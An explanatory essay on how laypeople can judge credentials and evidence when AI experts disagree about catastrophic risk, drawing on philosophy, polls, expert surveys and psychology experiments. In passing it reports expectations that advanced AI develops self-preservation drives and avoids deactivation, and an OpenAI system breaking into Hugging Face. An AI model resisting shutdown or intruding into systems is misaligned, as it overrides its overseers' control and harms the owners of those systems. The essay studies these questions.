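# How laypeople weigh credentials when AI experts disagree about catastrophe

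## What a layperson has to judge, and what there is to go on

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Respected people hold each view, and most of the public cannot settle the matter by reading the technical arguments. Anyone in that position is a layperson in this dispute, even if they are learned in other fields, and has to rely on others. Philosophers use the word *deference* for believing something because someone who seems to know better believes it. Deference is simple enough when the experts agree, but when they contradict each other, a layperson has to find a reason to lean towards one of them or settle somewhere in between, without being able to check the reasoning.

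### The warnings of September 2026 and their critics

The dispute reached a mass audience in the second week of September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the first large stage of building a language model. In his opening post on X, reproduced in *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026), Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and self-improving superintelligence would help build its own more capable successors. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to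 Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the researcher's case. He thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He also says that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

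Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. A colleague, Samuel Marks, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and that his worry was superintelligence, a qualification many retellings left out.

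Such numbers had circulated among researchers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's alongside those of Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field (10% to 20%), Elon Musk (as high as 20%) and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (25%). The figures are not directly comparable. Hinton's is for extinction within three decades, according to *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), while Hubinger's covers a single decade. Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could stop well short of extinction.

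The critics objected on several grounds. Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute, regards Terminator scenarios as a large distraction from real issues, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), which paraphrases her remarks to the Guardian. In October, she and her Oxford colleague Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Expert Comment* (2026) that a public which funds and fuels a technology its makers call an existential risk should demand more than promises of economic growth.

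Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific" and that the situation is still controllable. In the same AFP story, Geo News' *Doomsday tech* (2026), Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley, describes how an out-of-control future system might spread new pathogens or provoke a nuclear war. The two professors leave the reader with opposite impressions, but they don't disagree on everything. Abbass wants governments to regulate AI, and Russell stresses that his fear does not concern today's systems.

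The science writer Philip Ball attacks the reliability of the people giving the warnings. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. The journalist Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), is more afraid of humans who use AI to oppress and kill other humans.

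None of these critics gives their own estimate to compare with Hubinger's 10%. Wachter's complaint is about what deserves attention, and one could accept it while granting a small chance of extinction. Abbass rejects giving percentages at all. A layperson will find that the two sides often answer different questions instead of directly contradicting each other.

The same fact about a speaker can also count for or against them. Ball treats a job in the industry as a reason to discount what someone says about AI. To the editors of Axios, ignoring lab employees seems reckless because they see models that the public has not. But the editors also concede that the warnings are "impossible to validate or appraise". The reader has to decide whether a job at a lab is a sign of knowledge or a source of bias, and cannot do so from the warnings alone.

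### Goldman's two experts and five kinds of evidence

The American philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this predicament its standard form in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice, in his sense, either has no opinions on a subject or has too little confidence in them to use them in deciding between experts. Two putative experts then contradict each other. Can the novice have good reason to believe one of them over the other? Goldman traced the difficulty back to Plato, who had wondered how a person without medical knowledge could tell a real doctor from a pretender. A more recent philosopher, John Hardwig, had argued that a layperson's trust in experts is to a large extent blind. Goldman thought this too gloomy, and listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

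1. The arguments that each expert gives, for their own view and against the rival's. Much of an expert's case rests on statements that outsiders cannot check, which Goldman called *esoteric*. An outsider can still watch how the exchange goes, for instance whether Russell has an answer to Abbass's complaint about percentages. Goldman warned that quick and smooth replies may come from practice in debating, with no greater knowledge behind them.
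2. Agreement from other experts. Marks's agreement with Hubinger is evidence of this kind, and its value depends on whether Marks came to his view by a route of his own.
3. Appraisals of the expert by people able to judge expertise. Credentials belong here: a degree, post, prize or publication record is an outward sign that somebody competent once assessed this person. Hinton has a Nobel Prize, and Russell and Wachter have chairs at famous universities.
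4. Interests and biases. Hubinger works for a company that is about to sell shares to the public. Coxon says he has left the industry.
5. Track record. Goldman suspected that this might be the novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that anybody can check later. Only an astronomer can work out the date of a distant eclipse, but on the day itself everyone can look up.

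Track record is also the hardest criterion to apply to AI catastrophe. Human extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast, and every year without it is compatible with both Hubinger's estimate and a much lower one. A layperson has to rely on what the same people predicted about nearer matters, such as how fast the models would improve, and then judge how far success at those predictions carries over to predicting catastrophe.

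In weighing the arguments on this list, a layperson has to ask why the experts disagree and how much to read into each one's confidence. Credentials matter only once the layperson has decided what would make someone an expert on this question. The layperson also has to judge the experts' interests, count how many others agree with them, and compare their past predictions with events. Finally, the layperson has to combine this evidence, which will seldom all support the same side, into one degree of belief. Goldman held only that in some cases a novice can have better grounds for believing one expert than the other.

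### What makes a source trustworthy

Goldman asked which expert a novice ought to believe, while psychologists have mostly asked what people perceive in someone they trust. The psychologists' vocabulary recurs throughout research on experts. It goes back to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who wanted to explain trust inside organisations, such as between employees and managers. Their model divides trustworthiness into three parts. Ability is skill and knowledge in a particular domain. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts, beyond any wish for profit. Integrity is adherence to principles that this person finds acceptable, above all honesty.

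Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme, psychologists at the University of Münster, adapted the idea to experts whom laypeople meet online. Their Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory (2015) concerns epistemic trust, which is trust in what a person says. It consists of 14 pairs of opposite adjectives, and respondents mark where an expert falls between the two adjectives in each pair. Pairs such as competent/incompetent and qualified/unqualified measure perceived expertise, the inventory's name for ability. Sincere/insincere helps measure integrity, and considerate/inconsiderate helps measure benevolence.

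The same speaker can be strong on one part of trustworthiness and weak on another. Coxon gave up his job, which a listener may take as a sign of integrity, but that doesn't show he can forecast what a superintelligence would do. Hinton's prize is evidence of ability, but Mayer and his colleagues would add that ability is specific to a domain, so someone can be outstanding at designing neural networks and have no special insight into how states or companies would react to a dangerous one. A high score on the Münster inventory means only that respondents find an expert trustworthy. Judging whether the expert deserves that trust takes the kind of evidence Goldman describes.

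### Odds and the likelihood ratio

Weighing such evidence goes more easily with a little arithmetic. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the chance of rain is 20%, the odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 4. (News stories often write "odds" where they mean probability. Hubinger's 10% is a probability, and the corresponding odds are 1 to 9.) The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The two combine by multiplication:

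new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance of rain, and a neighbour who always studies the sky sets off with an umbrella. In the past, when the forecast was the same, she carried one on 80% of the days that turned out wet and 20% of the days that stayed dry. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, so seeing her umbrella changes the odds of rain from 1:4 to 4:4, which is a 50% chance. Counting days gives the same result. Out of 100 such days, she carries an umbrella on 16 of the 20 wet days and 16 of the 80 dry days, so half of her umbrella days are wet. If she had left without it, the ratio would have been 20 divided by 80, or one quarter, and the chance of rain would have dropped to about 6%.

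Another neighbour carries an umbrella every day. His umbrella is equally probable in wet and dry weather, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If a man never looks at the sky and copies the first neighbour, anyone who has already seen her umbrella learns nothing from his. Goldman made this point about experts, arguing that a follower who would agree with the leader whether or not the leader was right adds no weight to the leader's opinion.

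A warning about AI works in the same way. Hubinger's post should move listeners only to the extent that he would have been less likely to write it if the danger were negligible. Sceptics who say that scary warnings attract investors by making a company's products seem powerful are assuming he would have been about as likely to write it either way, because the marketing motive would exist whether or not the danger was real. People who find the post convincing think he would have been less likely to write it if the danger were negligible.

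Abbass pressed on a weak spot in the comparison with rain. The neighbour's 80% and 20% come from years of days on which anyone could see whether it rained. Nobody has a record of worlds in which AI did and did not kill everyone, so the ratio for an expert's warning rests on judgement, as does the 10% itself. Axios notes that inside a lab such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash. Doing the arithmetic doesn't make up for the missing record, but it does require a person to say how much a warning ought to count, and to apply the same rule to the experts they like and the experts they don't.

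### How worried people say they are

Many people already have some view. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of American adults published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That included 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. In an AP-NORC poll a week later, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from mid-September, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they would rather slow development than stop it.

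The figures depend heavily on the question. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. In the same survey, 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control. SmarterArticles, which cites that survey, also describes one that Public First carried out for Politico on 13 to 15 September 2026. Of 2,064 adults, 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total is 63% with the moderate answers and 37% without them.

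Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. A respondent who put the chance at 12%, in line with Hubinger, could honestly tell Quinnipiac that she was very concerned and tell YouGov that it was not likely. Answers also depend on whether people have to choose between risks. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The question about pace is an even looser measure of views on extinction, since someone thinking only of jobs can answer "too fast".

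The rise from YouGov's 53% to Public First's 63% could come from the wording alone, because the two pollsters asked different questions. It is therefore weak evidence that Coxon and Hubinger changed public opinion, although SmarterArticles says that the September week moved the numbers. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives was little changed, at 53% in September. That gives no sign of a general swing in mood, but the question leaves out human survival, so it can't show whether opinion on that changed.

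Even a clear rise in concern would not show whom people had believed. In the weeks before the September polls, Americans could have heard Coxon, Hubinger, several critics, a warning from OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and the news that an OpenAI system had broken into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. No pollster had a comparison group that had heard only Hubinger. Quinnipiac University also found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Since 73% were concerned about survival, at least 47% were both concerned and distrustful. The percentages don't show whether these people believed researchers such as Coxon over the executives or worry because they distrust the companies, whatever any researcher says.

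To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same warning from different speakers, then compare what each group believes. Such experiments seem scarce for AI catastrophe. Many more have been done on climate change and COVID-19, but experts were less evenly divided on those subjects, so the results may not be the same for AI.

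## Finding out why the experts disagree

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe. If one has inspected it and the other has only seen photographs, a layperson can sensibly believe the first. But if both have inspected it and agree about every crack, they may still disagree because one wants it to bear three times its heaviest expected load and the other is content with twice. Degrees and job titles help identify the person who knows more. They help much less when two people know the same things but start from different assumptions, and hardly at all when the disagreement is about how much risk to accept. So it makes sense to find out why AI experts disagree before comparing their credentials.

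### How laypeople explain a dispute

People who hear experts contradict each other usually form some idea of why. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, studied those ideas with an online panel of 342 American adults. Each participant saw seven of 56 forecasts of the kind that appear in the news, such as the number of murders in the United States five years ahead, or whether Miami will be under water within 50 years. For each forecast, they rated how often experts disagree, and then how complex and random the matter is, how much the experts know, how competent and biased they are, and how readily they admit uncertainty.

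To find out why participants thought experts disagree, the researchers looked at which other ratings rose or fell with perceived disagreement. They did not ask participants directly because when Johnson did so in 2003, 55% of respondents chose every explanation offered.

People's explanations for disagreement varied. Among the half who scored lower on tests of number skills and reasoning, perceived disagreement was correlated only with lower perceived competence. Among the higher-scoring half, who also tended to have more education, it was correlated about equally with complexity, chance and bias. People who said they knew little about a field linked disagreement to incompetence, while those who said they knew some or a lot linked it to bias. Self-rated knowledge was unrelated to test scores, so the people who felt informed and suspected bias were not simply the higher scorers. These are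 correlations, so they can't show whether people see disagreement and infer incompetence or the other way round.

In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) presented 605 Americans with one of three real disputes, about dark matter, marijuana or sea level rise, and asked them to rate the likelihood of 30 possible causes of the disagreement. A second sample of 373 read about dietary salt or nanotechnology. Education made no separate difference, and Dieckmann and Johnson suspect that in earlier work it had stood in for knowledge of science. Attitudes mattered more. In the nanotechnology group, people who doubted the credibility of scientists rated every kind of reason as more likely, including the innocent one that the subject is hard. Dieckmann and Johnson interpret this as a sign of general mistrust.

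The ratings fell into three groups: competence with research methods, private interests with values, and complexity with uncertainty. *Lay Americans' views of why scientists disagree with each other* (2018), a survey experiment with 453 people, had also found that respondents did not distinguish competence from method or interests from values. This would mislead people about the AI dispute. A researcher who distrusts long theoretical arguments differs in method from one who relies on them, but a listener who doesn't separate method from competence will conclude that one of them is not very competent. And someone who wants to fix present harms first is expressing a value, which may have nothing to do with who pays them.

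German respondents in studies by the psychologists Eva Thomm and Rainer Bromme did distinguish method from competence. In one of those studies 88% had an academic degree, and the questionnaire was different too, so it is hard to say what made the difference. In *Why do experts disagree?* (2017), Thomm, Barzilai and Bromme gave 184 university students one controversy from biology and one from history. The students attributed both largely to the complexity of the topic, but they also cited research methods in biology, and researchers' backgrounds and motives in history.

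People also explain disagreements differently depending on what they know about the speakers. Stadtler, Scharrer and Bromme (2013), in *How Do Readers Explain the Occurrence of Conflicts in Science Texts?*, had 194 German secondary school students read contradictory information about cholesterol, supposedly written by doctors or by school students. Readers blamed the writers' shortcomings more when the writers were school students. They more readily blamed the unsettled state of medical knowledge when the writers were doctors, especially when the contradiction was between separate documents by different doctors. Gottschling (2021), in *Down to the source!*, ran four experiments with 441 people on the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Participants blamed motives more when one scientist worked at a university and the other for a company. The difference was about half a standard deviation,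 though the estimate is imprecise (0.09 to 0.97).

None of these experiments concerned AI. If the pattern carries over, knowing who employs Hubinger is enough to make it tempting to explain his disagreement with Abbass by motive, whether or not motive has much to do with it. People also look to the source when they try to settle a dispute. *From Understanding to Deference* (Bromme, Thomm and Wolf, 2015) reports interviews with 21 laypeople and 20 people with some medical knowledge about a conflict between medical experts. Both groups talked more about checking the source than about judging the claim themselves.

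### Two views of AI among 111 experts

The experts' own answers are a better guide to why they disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, several about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

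The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls the "AI as controllable tool" perspective, people who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

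These are tendencies, and the experts do not divide neatly into two camps. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which do not contradict each other.

Field also asked how well the experts knew some ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because they help it reach that goal. Much of the case for catastrophe depends on this argument. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit these figures.) Similarly, 58% knew at most the name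 of scalable oversight, which refers to ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

Experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the relationships were not strong. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so that knowledge accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about the harder concepts in ordinary machine learning.

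### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement by having opponents work on it together, a method called adversarial collaboration. The project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and followed a forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalists had ended with very different forecasts. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events) and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and people in the wider effective altruism community had recommended.

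Both sides forecast the same event, in which, by 2100, AI causes either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is narrower than what most people in the debate mean by AI catastrophe. It excludes a future in which humans permanently lose control but remain numerous and fairly prosperous.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall came from the sceptics' arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In odds, the final figures are about 1 to 830 and 1 to 4. A sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 200 to move from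 the first to the second.

The institute considered several explanations for the gap. Lack of effort explained it poorly, since the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The participants searched for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, including avoiding deactivation. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points.

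The two groups were closer on the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, such as a halving of the population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Because both the time span and the list of harms had changed, these figures don't show which change did more to bring the groups together. Either way, the word "sceptic" is a little misleading. One participant on that side wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

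The remaining disagreement was largely about starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from the fact that less intelligent species have often gone extinct when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents when humans spread. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. Vox's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) presented this as a disagreement about whether the burden of proof falls on those who predict catastrophe or those who predict safety.

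People who interpret new evidence in the same way can still end up further apart in percentage points if they start from different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, a concerned person puts it at 25%, and both agree that a new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The sceptic moves to 0.4% and the concerned person to 57%, so the gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 57.

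Philosophers disagree about whether experts should revise their views when their equals disagree with them. *The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) contrasts the view that holding firm is irrational with the view, common among philosophers of science, that it is permissible and even good for science. The failure to converge is therefore not proof that either group was being unreasonable.

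The institute chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't show how far apart AI experts are in general. The forecasts are also old. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) was published in the journal Risk Analysis, but the discussions took place in the spring of 2023.

### Are the sceptics just less familiar with the arguments?

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety research. Even if the less familiar experts are less worried, it doesn't follow that they are wrong.

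The correlation between knowledge and worry is hard to interpret because worried people choose to study the subject. Field's correlations cover the whole sample, including about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the same Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. They know the vocabulary because it's their job, and many of them presumably took the job because they were worried. People who can explain what a rising sign is are more likely than average to believe in astrology, and that is no evidence for astrology. But epidemiologists also know more about pandemics than the public does and worry more about them, with good reason. A layperson can't tell from the correlation alone which case AI resembles.

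Two other findings come closer to a test. Field randomly gave each participant one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and the fourth a news article that avoided the subject of extinction, and then asked for the ratings again. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey. A reading of under five minutes also teaches people little. The institute's sceptics spent far longer, a median of 80 hours. By the end they could state the opposing case well and still put the risk at 0.12%, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their view. But most of them were professional-standard forecasters, not AI researchers, so the result may not carry over to a machine-learning professor who has never met the argument.

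That professor's opinion does deserve less weight. Someone who has never come across the main argument for danger would probably call the danger overstated whether or not the argument was sound, so the likelihood ratio of the opinion is near 1. A layperson should then largely set the opinion aside, without concluding the opposite. The same goes for a safety researcher who was frightened before reading any of the research and would have been frightened whatever it contained.

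### Writing the claims out and sorting them

Laypeople can't run an eight-week collaboration, but they can borrow its first step, which was to make both sides talk about the same thing. For each expert, they can write down the event, the date by which it is supposed to happen, and any condition attached, such as "if companies build superintelligence without a way to control it", leaving a blank for anything the expert didn't specify.

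Two of Field's respondents, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, gave answers that seem to clash:

| | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | "The most pressing current risk is not 'evil AI destroying humanity'" but corporations using AI unethically | "The biggest risk is that people rule out [catastrophic risk] as impossible" |
| Event | Unethical use of AI by corporations, compared with destruction by AI | A catastrophe caused by AI |
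| Date | Now | None |
| Condition | None | None |
| Claim about the event | The first is more pressing | It is possible |

The two respondents may not disagree, although the first sounds sceptical and the second alarmed. A person who gave extinction a 5% chance by 2100 and thought corporate misuse was doing more damage this year could agree with both statements. To find out whether the respondents disagree, one would have to ask both for the probability of the same event by the same date.

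If a conflict remains, the next step is to decide which of four main types it is, though a real dispute may mix them.

- **Facts.** Evidence available today could settle the matter. Another of Field's respondents wrote that current language models have no motivations or objectives of their own. That is a claim about existing systems, and people who study those systems are the ones to ask.
- **Forecasts.** The sides expect different futures. The institute's 0.12% and 20% belong here, because both groups were answering the same question. It is worth asking each expert what they take as the normal course of events and why.
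- **Definitions.** The sides use one word for different things. A reader who commented on the institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Two people who shared that outlook could quote 4% and 20% for "catastrophe" without disagreeing about anything.
- **Values.** The sides expect the same things and care about them differently. How large a chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for the benefits of AI is a question of this kind, and a professor of computer science has no special authority on it.

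The first respondent's phrase "most pressing" mixes two of these. One is a judgement about how much harm corporations are doing, and expertise counts there. The other is a preference for dealing with present harm before uncertain future harm, which listeners have to weigh for themselves.

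## Deciding who counts as an expert

Once a layperson has written out what each side claims and found a real disagreement about facts or forecasts, the next step is to decide whose opinion on that claim is worth having. This depends on *relevant expertise*, meaning knowledge of the question in dispute rather than standing in another field. A professor of computer science, for example, may not have it. People recognise relevant expertise well in simple cases, but less well when they know what the expert thinks and have strong views of their own.

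### Matching a question to a discipline

Bromme and Thomm tested how well 98 undergraduates could identify relevant experts, in a study the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes in WAMC's *We May Not Need An Electorate Of Scientists* (2016). The students read texts about climate change or physics, adapted from articles in Nature and Science, and judged which of several experts, including a biologist, an economist, an earth scientist and a physicist, might have contributed to each. For comparison, Bromme and Thomm used the publication database Scopus to find the journals and topics of the articles each original paper had cited, and calculated how pertinent each discipline was. The students' judgements correlated strongly with these calculations for every text, although most students said they knew very little about the subject.

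Lombrozo points out that undergraduates probably know more science than the average voter. She also notes that each side in a public controversy usually has experts from the relevant disciplines, so matching topics to disciplines doesn't help the public work out which experts are more likely to be right.

Even matching an argument about AI catastrophe to the relevant discipline is hard. An article on X-rays mostly cites physicists, but an article arguing that a superintelligence would kill everyone might cite computer scientists, philosophers, economists and biologists. A reader who counted the citations would find several disciplines and no way to rank them.

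### A critic from the wrong field

News stories often give only a job title and an employer for each speaker. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on how people use these details. The participants were 105 Australian psychology students in the first, 110 people of 22 nationalities from an online panel in the second, and 105 Australians from the same panel in the third. Everyone read 16 news items of about 50 words, with real headlines from Nature or Science. In each item, a scientist made a claim within their own field, and a second person with the same title called the findings debatable.

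The researchers varied this critic's field and whether the critic had a vested interest, meaning something to gain or lose depending on whether people believed the claim. When an ecologist made the claim, for instance, the critic was either another ecologist or a microbiologist. A biomedical scientist disputing a claim about weight worked either for a university or for a maker of weight loss pills. In other items the vested interest was a rival theory. After each item, participants rated from 0 to 10 how trustworthy the original scientist was and how much they believed the claim.

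In all three samples, a critic from the wrong field did less damage to the scientist and to the claim than one from the right field. The effect size in the table is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| | Students | International panel | Australian panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the scientist, critic from the same field | 5.83 | 6.03 | 6.55 |
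| Trust in the scientist, critic from another field | 6.54 | 6.55 | 7.05 |
| Effect size | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Belief in the claim, critic from the same field | 5.54 | 5.94 | 6.37 |
| Belief in the claim, critic from another field | 6.19 | 6.24 | 6.83 |
| Effect size | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The differences are real but modest, between 0.3 and 0.7 of a point. In each sample, the critic's field affected trust in the original scientist only among participants who scored higher on a test of science knowledge or, in the third experiment, scientific reasoning.

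The critic's vested interest mattered mainly to the students. They believed the claim a little more when its critic had something to gain (6.06 against 5.67, effect size 0.21), and trusted the scientist slightly more too (effect size 0.15). In the two panel samples, neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. In the third experiment, the researchers also asked participants about the critic. They trusted a critic with a vested interest less (3.96 against 4.95) and a critic from the wrong field much less (3.39 against 5.52, effect size 0.93). Being from the wrong field lowered the microbiologist's rating by about two points, but the ecologist he had criticised regained only half a point.

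That is less than one would expect if people reasoned consistently. A criticism from someone who knows no ecology has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it should hardly affect belief in the claim. Every version of every item included a critic, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of critic but could not measure how much either one lowered belief.

The experiments have other limits. The topics were deliberately politically neutral, none concerned AI, and the critics gave no reasons. The cues were also easy to miss. In the third experiment, participants correctly judged whether a critic had suitable expertise in about 14 of 16 cases, but whether there was a conflict of interest in only 12, when guessing would give 8. Readers could tell from the job titles that a microbiologist worked outside the relevant field, but they can learn less from titles when Abbass and Russell, both professors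 of computing, contradict each other about extinction.

### A scientist or a news article

One experiment varied the source of claims about AI, though the claims were not about catastrophe. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, randomly divided into five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut buildings' energy use, and two read that AI could consume as much electricity as whole countries. In each pair, one text credited the information to scientists and the other to a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

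Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing gave it 8.5 on average. The positive message raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from scientists and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative message lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from scientists and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The source made a statistically detectable difference to only one outcome, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes compared, that one result could easily be chance.

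People may still care whether a scientist or a journalist is speaking. The two versions differed by only a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" in place of "a recent news article", and the figures were identical. A reader could reasonably assume that the news article was reporting research. Participants also heard from only one source. In the Australian experiments, where two people disagreed, the critic's field mattered.

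The result suggests that when nobody contradicts it, a claim with figures in it can change people's minds about AI regardless of who makes it. The negative text was about electricity, but its readers also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points on the same scale. If warnings about catastrophe work the same way, a layperson who reads a single frightening article may accept its conclusion before asking who wrote it. No comparable experiment on such warnings seems to exist.

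### The same author with two conclusions

In these experiments, participants had little reason to want one side to be right. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, studied what happens when people do have a reason. In an experiment he published with Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman in 2011, about 1,500 American adults imagined that a friend had asked whether a book's author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The author of the climate change book had a doctorate in a relevant field from one major university, a post at another, and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an excerpt in which he called climate change an established danger, and others read one in which the same author called the evidence unsettled.

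*Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010), the press release on the study, compares individualists, who prize personal initiative and tend to resist restrictions on business, with egalitarians, who care more about reducing inequality. When the author said that climate change was a danger, individualists were roughly 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to call him an expert. When he said the evidence was unsettled, egalitarians were roughly 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. The researchers found a similar pattern with authors who wrote about nuclear waste and about handguns. The gap would be smaller between Americans whose values are less sharply opposed.

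The obvious explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people count whoever agrees with them as an expert in order to protect a belief their social group shares. A more charitable explanation is that the participants were sensibly lowering their opinion of experts whose claims seemed implausible, as you would if an astronomer told you that the moon is a hologram.

An unbiased reader can rate the same credentials differently depending on what the author concludes. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that climate change is dangerous and, judging by an author's career, 90% sure that the author is a real expert. Suppose also that real experts get such questions right 80% of the time and people with hollow credentials get them right half the time. If the author says that climate change is dangerous, the probability that he is a real expert rises to 93%. If he says that it isn't, the probability falls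 to 82%.

By the same calculation, the reader's confidence in the climate danger should also fall, from 90% to about 73%, after she hears a probable expert deny it. A reader who lowers her estimate of the author's expertise but stays at 90% has used her belief to dismiss the evidence against it. Kahan's question about the author cannot by itself distinguish these two readers. And because participants had to say whether the author was an expert, a small change in many people's confidence could change a large share of their answers.

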